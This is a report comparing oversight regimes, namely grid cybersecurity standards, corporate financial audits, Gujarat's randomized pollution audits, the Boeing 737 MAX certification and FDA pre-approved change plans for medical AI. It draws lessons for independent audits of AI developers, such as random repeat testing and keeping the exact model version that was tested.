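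NERC (2019) described a company that reported all ten of its violations itself, but most of them only after it received the audit notification letter and found them while preparing. The coming audit evidently made the company look harder, which is useful, but this also suggests that it had not been looking hard enough before. The number of self-reports is therefore hard to interpret. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the western regional body, records a 50% rise in cybersecurity self-reports in four years and lists several possible reasons, including stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards.

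### CIP-010 and the recorded baseline

An auditor who comes every three years sees a control room on only a few days out of more than a thousand. CIP-010 covers the time in between. It requires a company to keep a baseline configuration for its medium- and high-impact systems, recording five things:

- the operating system, or the built-in firmware if there is none;
- commercial and open-source applications;
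- custom software;
- the network ports through which other machines can connect;
- security patches.

Suppose a vendor releases a new version of the program that shows operators how much power is flowing on each line, and a power company wants to install it in a high-impact control centre. CIP-010 requires several steps because the new version departs from the baseline.

1. Staff confirm that the software comes from the vendor and that nobody has altered it, if the vendor provides a way to check.
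2. They work out which security controls the change could affect, such as password rules or blocked ports.
3. They try it in a test environment, or on the live system in a way that limits the harm, and record the results. Medium-impact systems are exempt from this step.
4. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change, and staff document the approval.
5. After installation, staff check that the security controls still work. They have 30 days to update the baseline.

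The company makes all these decisions itself. CIP-010 has no equivalent of the reactor rule's eight criteria, which require the regulator's approval for some changes. The auditor gets a trail of records to compare with the machines.

The company must also search for changes that bypassed this process. At least once every 35 days, it must compare its high-impact systems with their baselines, then document and investigate any unauthorised difference. If the check finds an open port missing from the record, a technician may have forgotten to close it after a repair, or an intruder may have opened it. An unauthorised change made just after one check could go unnoticed for five weeks. Medium-impact systems are exempt from the 35-day check.

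A system can match its baseline and still be easy to attack, because the company may have approved something unsafe. CIP-010 therefore also requires a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months. Texas RE's *Vulnerability and Configuration Management* describes two kinds of assessment, a paper one, in which staff review the configuration, and an active one, in which they probe the system with scanning tools. High-impact systems need an active assessment at least every 36 months where that is technically feasible. Companies generally run it on a test copy, since scanning can crash old control equipment. They must then plan how to fix the problems they find.

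A baseline can miss important changes if it doesn't list the right things. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves by updating its underlying model, without changing anything in the baseline. The operating system, ports and patches would all match the record while the tool gave operators different advice. FERC's 2026 audits found AI tools increasingly embedded in protected networks, so this is already a practical concern. Companies generally kept the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information.

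The CIP standards are also hard to apply to cloud services, because they were written when power companies kept their computers on their own premises. A cloud provider often hides the details of its machines from customers, so the power company cannot write a proper baseline, and the provider is unlikely to let it run an active vulnerability assessment. In 2025, FERC found that two companies using cloud services for functions such as controlling access could not demonstrate compliance. Some vendors had advertised their services as compliant when the services met only part of the standards.

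A power company remains responsible for work it hires a contractor to do. One company had paid an outside firm to make sure its firewall rules were up to date and necessary. The firm did not do the work and the company did not check, so unneeded connections stayed open.

### The $10 million penalty

On 25 January 2019 NERC announced a settlement in which a utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. The previous record penalty for security violations, set the year before, was $2.7 million (Steptoe, *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*). NERC concluded that the violations together posed a serious risk to the grid. In its notice, it described long durations and "repeated failures to implement physical and cyber security protections" (quoted in SecureWorld, 2019). The settlement also imposed continuing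 compliance obligations on the utility (Mondaq, *NERC Enforcement Of The Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*, 2019).

NERC did not name the company, citing security concerns, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. A week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019), in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, cited several industry sources who identified it as Duke Energy. If they were right, the penalty was around 0.04% of the company's annual revenue and may have hurt its managers more than its finances.

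Mabee (2019), a campaigner on grid security, asked FERC to release the company's name and the full settlement, arguing that the secrecy raised serious questions of public interest. He also filed a freedom of information request for the names in ten penalty cases, including this one, which FERC (2019) refused. In 2020 FERC and NERC staff decided to stop publishing even the redacted notices for CIP violations.

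Secrecy is defensible while a weakness remains open, because attackers could use a public notice to find it. It is harder to defend once the company has made repairs. If the company's name stays secret, customers, investors and state regulators cannot put pressure on it, and researchers cannot compare its audit results with its later record.

### Whether the audits reward paperwork

Critics have long complained that CIP audits reward paperwork over security. An auditor can more easily see that a form is missing than judge whether a network would withstand a capable attacker, so companies have reason to spend their money on paperwork. A technician who installs an urgent patch on the day it appears but forgets to record the approval has put the company in violation. Another standard, CIP-007, gives companies 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing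 the risk. A company could therefore leave a known vulnerability unpatched for ten weeks without violating that standard.

Reported violations give the critics some support. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported cases in 2025, while the most-reported operations and planning standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). NERC explains that the most-reported CIP standards, including CIP-010, cover tasks that companies perform very often. A company that makes hundreds of changes a year has hundreds of chances to miss a step, and most lapses do little harm. Problems with cloud services are stronger evidence for the critics. FERC itself lists better security among the cloud's possible benefits, yet a company that moves a control system there may fail an audit because it cannot produce the required records.

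The reply is that some of this paperwork is security work. Without a baseline record of its systems, a company can't tell an intruder's changes from its own. The neglected firewall violated the rules and could have let an intruder in. An auditor found it by asking for proof that someone had done the required work.

Auditors have also tried to look beyond the documents. MRO's *It All Starts with Risk* says its staff ask companies which risks they have considered and how they control them. The answers can affect how much the auditors test and sample, on that visit and later. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* summarises a similar warning from FERC's audits, that a policy is not enough unless staff apply it consistently and can show that they do.

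These are good answers to the charge that the records are useless, but they don't show that audited companies are hard to attack, and neither do incident figures. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). That may mean that the defences work, or that companies didn't notice some intrusions. Until recently, the standards required little monitoring inside their networks.

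### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The older CIP standards concentrate on the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a group of control computers. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 showed the weakness of relying on a boundary. Attackers hid malicious code in a genuine, digitally signed software update, which thousands of organisations installed themselves. CIP-010 would have helped little, because the update came from the real vendor, passed the check for tampering, and would have entered the baseline as an approved change.

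In June 2025 FERC approved a standard on internal network security monitoring in its order *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). Companies will have to watch the traffic between machines inside the perimeter for anything unusual, such as a display computer that suddenly starts sending commands to a substation. The rule covers all high-impact systems, but only those medium-impact systems with certain outside network connections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025).

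FERC also told NERC to extend the monitoring standard to some systems outside the perimeter, such as those that control who can enter it. FERC approved the new version on 10 August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* put the start of the original requirements about three years away, with two more years for many companies, whose deadline will fall almost a decade after the SolarWinds attack.

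The monitoring rule still doesn't cover low-impact systems, although an attacker who took over many of them at once could do as much damage as one who took over a large control centre. A rule from FERC (2026), published in March, addresses part of this risk by approving stronger protections for these systems, including identity checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic.

The system will also soon cover new companies. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). In 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid almost at once after a power line fault, leaving operators with a sudden surplus of electricity. Some of the sites that train and run AI models may therefore face mandatory outside checks of their electricity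 use before their owners face any on the models.

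## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: corporate accounts and factory pollution

A company listed on a US stock exchange chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, unlike power companies and nuclear plants, which cannot choose who audits or inspects them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress tried to make auditors less dependent on their clients but still let companies hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a more drastic change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors from a common fund.

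### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron kept debts and failing investments out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. The accounting rules of the time allowed this only if independent investors supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital, and in one important case they had not. In November 2001 Enron corrected several years of accounts, which cut its reported profits by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

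Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they noted that the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it as a client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off the Enron work.

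When regulators began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

The fees are an obvious explanation for Andersen's leniency, but Enron had also hidden information from its auditors, and a single case cannot show how much each mattered. The general argument about conflicts of interest applies beyond Enron, even when auditors are honest. Companies that can choose their auditors will tend to prefer lenient ones, and a firm known for leniency will win more work. Some psychologists add that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try.

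The need for a good reputation wasn't enough to keep Andersen honest, though it is the usual answer to concerns about who pays auditors. The argument is that investors will ignore the signature of a firm that approves anything, so an honest firm should be worth more to its clients. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

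### What Congress changed

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* the summer after Enron's bankruptcy. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. Before that, the profession had largely supervised itself, with firms reviewing one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a fee on listed companies.

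The act also bans an audit firm from selling some other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, and internal audit. The ban reduces the income a firm could lose by upsetting a client and prevents auditors from checking their own work. A firm can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. This committee, made up of directors who do not work for the company, also hires the auditor and sets the fee. Managers therefore have less power over the auditor, although the company still pays it.

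The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. The new partner may notice a problem that the old one had grown used to, but works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

The act also covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its rules are followed. Managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on them. Suppose a company forbids staff to record a sale until the warehouse confirms that the goods have left. An auditor can pick sales from different months, look for the confirmations, and try to enter a sale without one. If the control works, the auditor has some reason to trust the thousands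 of sales the auditor did not check.

This approach could help with the hypothetical claim that a model rarely gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The developer might require a separate team to repeat the tests before anyone installs a new biology filter. An auditor who confirmed that staff had followed this rule all year would know something about the filters in use between visits, which they could not learn by testing the current filter.

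### What an audit opinion asserts

A company's managers write its accounts, and an auditor then gives an opinion on them. Most companies want an unqualified opinion, which means that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, that is $10 million, so they might not pursue a $1 million error unless it was a sign of a more serious problem.

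The opinion offers only reasonable assurance, as a grid audit does, and managers who collude to forge documents can deceive an auditor. An unqualified opinion also does not mean that the company is well run, that its shares are worth buying, or that it will survive. A company that loses money every year can still get an unqualified opinion if it reports the losses properly and warns of any serious doubt about its survival.

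### How often audits fall short

PCAOB inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. They review some of the firm's finished audits rather than auditing the companies again, reading the working papers and interviewing the auditors. In 2024 they examined parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). They choose many audits because the risks are high and some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. KPMG got lists of planned inspections from people at the PCAOB, which allowed it to improve its files in advance. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle that matter and a separate one about staff cheating in training exams.

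The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, the auditor might have relied on a client's list of sales without checking that it was complete. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest US firms, the first four known as the Big Four. The 2025 figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and from the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession.

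| Firm | Inspected in 2023 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six combined | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Smaller firms did worse. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and an estimated 39% in 2024. Among firms that it inspects every three years and that are outside the global networks, the 2024 estimate was 61%. These figures are not the failure rate for all audits, because inspectors look for difficult ones.

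A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. This is more reassuring about the accounts than about the audits, because most companies' accounts are roughly right and an auditor who did no work would usually give the correct opinion. The PCAOB says its inspectors typically don't have enough information to tell whether a poorly audited company made a material error, so the audit firm has to do more work to find out.

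Some auditors have done almost no work. In May 2024 the SEC shut down B F Borgers, a Colorado firm large enough for the PCAOB to inspect every year, for fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates.

### The audit regulator in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards.

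The board's budget fell by 9.4% for 2026 (Law360, *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*), to about $362 million. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, wants to "get back to the basics" of rigorous and consistent audits. Inspectors will focus more on firms' quality-control systems. But in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

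These changes make the 2025 results hard to interpret. EY attributes its record low rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, while the actual rate was 8%. He also calculates that chance would produce so large a fall from 2024 only about once in 14,000 times. The fall could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them.

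Kramer also noticed that the four reports carried three different dates over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Firms see a draft and can ask the board to remove findings, and they can then appeal to the SEC. He suspects that one or more firms did so successfully, but acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. His trend also calls for caution because it starts in 2022. The Big Four rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so rates were also low under earlier boards.

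Outsiders could settle the question if they could see the drafts. For now, investors have to trust the PCAOB's account of the auditors, much as they trust the auditors' account of the companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced them because government inspections were not working. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

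The court knew about conflicts of interest and included several safeguards. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, which is stricter than the rule for US companies. It can also lose its certificate for a false report. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

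Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on an experiment covering the audits of 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that they identified as subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
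- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically within two weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

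Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors greatly understated pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Honest measurements would not bunch like that, so auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all the pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the limits, while the backchecks found that 56% were.

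Under the new rules, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Auditors' readings for soot and dust still bunched below the limit more than the backcheck readings did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

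The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The pollution board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the power or water in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at real risk of these penalties and made little difference to the rest. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the average effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

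### Which part of the treatment worked

Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the four parts together caused the improvement. It cannot show how much each part contributed, because every treated plant got all four. The researchers judged the sample too small to test the parts separately.

The pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants fell during 2009, then jumped at the start of 2010, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

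Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and they reported higher pollution at plants they audited under the new rules than at plants they audited under the old ones. This suggests that the new rules did not simply attract better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory tests would have to skip them. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result.

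### How far the result applies elsewhere

The experiment lasted two years, and its designers warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, a figure based mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

Any competent auditor can measure the wastewater of an unfamiliar factory, but a team of financial auditors needs months to learn how a bank keeps its books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in such cases. They also think reputation may restrain auditors better where there are only a few large firms, although they doubt it is enough without a regulator.

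Few organisations could audit frontier AI developers, which in this respect resemble banks more than textile factories. An auditor could still be drawn at random from three or four candidates, and paying auditors from a central pool doesn't require a large market. An insurer could also hire the auditor, as some people propose. The laws on AI audits in Illinois and on platform audits in the European Union each set their own rules for choosing an auditor.

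Backchecks may be the easiest part to copy. A second laboratory could repeat a random share of an auditor's tests on the same model and grade the answers by the same written rule. It would need the auditor's records, including the test requests and the model's answers. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The developer would also have to keep the exact version the auditor tested. If it had retrained the biology filter, nobody could tell whether a different result came from a careless auditor or a changed product.

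## Changes after approval: the Boeing 737 MAX and medical software

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing engineers let an automatic flight-control function move part of the tail about four times as far as they had first planned, but nobody fully redid the safety assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI ask it to approve specific future changes in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass.

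### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA. Each plane built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, the FAA delegated it to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. An engineer in the unit might read a colleague's test report on a pump and decide, on the FAA's behalf, that the pump met the standard.

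The FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, who also had to check the work the FAA had not delegated. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international team that the FAA convened after the crashes. The FAA at first let the unit approve about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX. It later handed over more, including safety documents on the function involved in the crashes.

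Regulators around the world delegate this way, partly because a manufacturer's engineers often understand its systems best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays closely involved, but it found signs of undue pressure on the engineers in Boeing's unit. Engineers had to try to settle concerns within the unit first, and anyone who spoke to the FAA about a technical question had to give the unit a summary. Boeing paid these engineers' whole salary, whereas an outside auditor usually has other clients.

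### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth new version. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it has changed, and any parts those changes affect, comply with the regulations, but it need not reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects. The rule on changes to nuclear plants has the same weakness.

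Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because the plane's new engines affected its handling, and in tight turns at high speed it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

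Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which included only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

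The higher limit also mattered because pilots take time to react. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing assumed they would recognise an unwanted activation within four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit in little more than two seconds. With the new limit, it would have moved the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and could continue for another five. If the sensor was still giving a false reading after the pilots had corrected the movement, MCAS could start again. Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed that the pilots would fully correct each before the next.

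Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to AirlineRatings, the company did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a simulator because of that rating. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in a less common range of flight conditions as "hazardous", which allows a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

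Another analysis covered combinations of failures. For the angle sensors, Boeing considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a much more likely failure, a false reading from a single sensor, far more dangerous.

FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the change to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* recounts that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and did not submit certification documents describing its expansion. An FAA official who had not heard about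 the expansion agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The same thing had happened to a different crew on the same plane the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned that the plane was diving. The captain switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely in Jakarta. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, records that he then logged a warning light and disagreements between the instruments, but not that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that he had switched off its motor. An engineer worked on the faults he had listed, and the plane took off again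 the next morning. The investigators also faulted Lion Air's maintenance and a Florida company that had supplied a component.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

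The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS, which compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA (2022) lists the safety issues it had to resolve, including the original system's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the stabiliser.

### A compliant aircraft

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. A 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, likewise found that they had followed the established certification process. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued in the *Final Committee Report* that two crashes of a "compliant" plane were clear evidence of a broken regulatory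 system.

Poor rules do not fully explain Boeing's conduct. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

The international team believed that MCAS would probably have had a safer design if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. That seems plausible, since an engineer who knew about the 2.5-degree limit could have asked what would happen if the single sensor failed. But the FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, and a larger staff would not have helped much if nobody had told them about this one.

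### The reform law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system might fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies. The law also gives the FAA a role in choosing who joins a manufacturer's delegated unit and lets it fine managers who interfere with the unit's work.

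The reforms have not removed every source of pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect the pay of the unit's engineers. Two of the 14 recommendations the Inspector General made in 2021 were still open in June 2026, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

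The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025 without restoring all its former powers. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. It also limited production of the MAX to 38 a month after a panel blew off one in flight in January 2024. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff alternated weeks performing the final checks and issuing certificates. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two groups made similar findings. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models again. The production limit had risen to 47 a month by then.

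Taking turns gave the FAA some evidence that Boeing's checks were sound. This evidence was weaker than that from the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat, because the two groups examined different planes and Boeing's staff knew about the comparison. The checks also covered only whether each plane matched its design and was fit to fly. The planes that crashed had the version of MCAS that the FAA had certified, so checking them against the design would not have revealed the flaw in MCAS.

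The FAA still decides whether to approve new versions of the MAX. In October 2026 it approved production of the largest, the MAX 10, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain whenever it obtains more data. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving such changes in advance, through what it now calls a predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. The agency published final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control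 Plan* (2025).

The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, describes the three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the company may make.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will develop and test each change, and sets the results it must achieve.
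- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA also wants to know how the changes could affect one another and what they would do in combination, which the Changed Product Rule did not adequately cover.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from scans, has such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its developers retrained it. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

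The check on groups can block a release even when the overall results pass. Suppose the plan for a different, hypothetical scan reader requires 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and doesn't allow sensitivity to fall by more than three percentage points on any brand of scanner. The company retrains the program and tests it on 400 scans with the disease and 600 without. It identifies 372 of the 400 (93%) and correctly clears 528 of the 600 (88%), so it meets both overall requirements. But 100 of the 400 scans with the disease came from one brand of scanner, and the program identifies only 84 of those, whereas the old version identified 92. Sensitivity on that brand has fallen by eight percentage points, so the company cannot release the new version under the plan.

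Some changes would fall outside this plan however well the program performed. If the FDA had approved the program to help radiologists read adults' scans, the company could not use the plan to sell it for reading children's scans or to let it make diagnoses without a radiologist. Either change would alter the device's intended use and require a new application. A similar plan for MCAS could have set 0.6 degrees as a fixed limit. Boeing would then have needed the FAA's approval to raise the limit, whether or not its engineers thought the change was significant.

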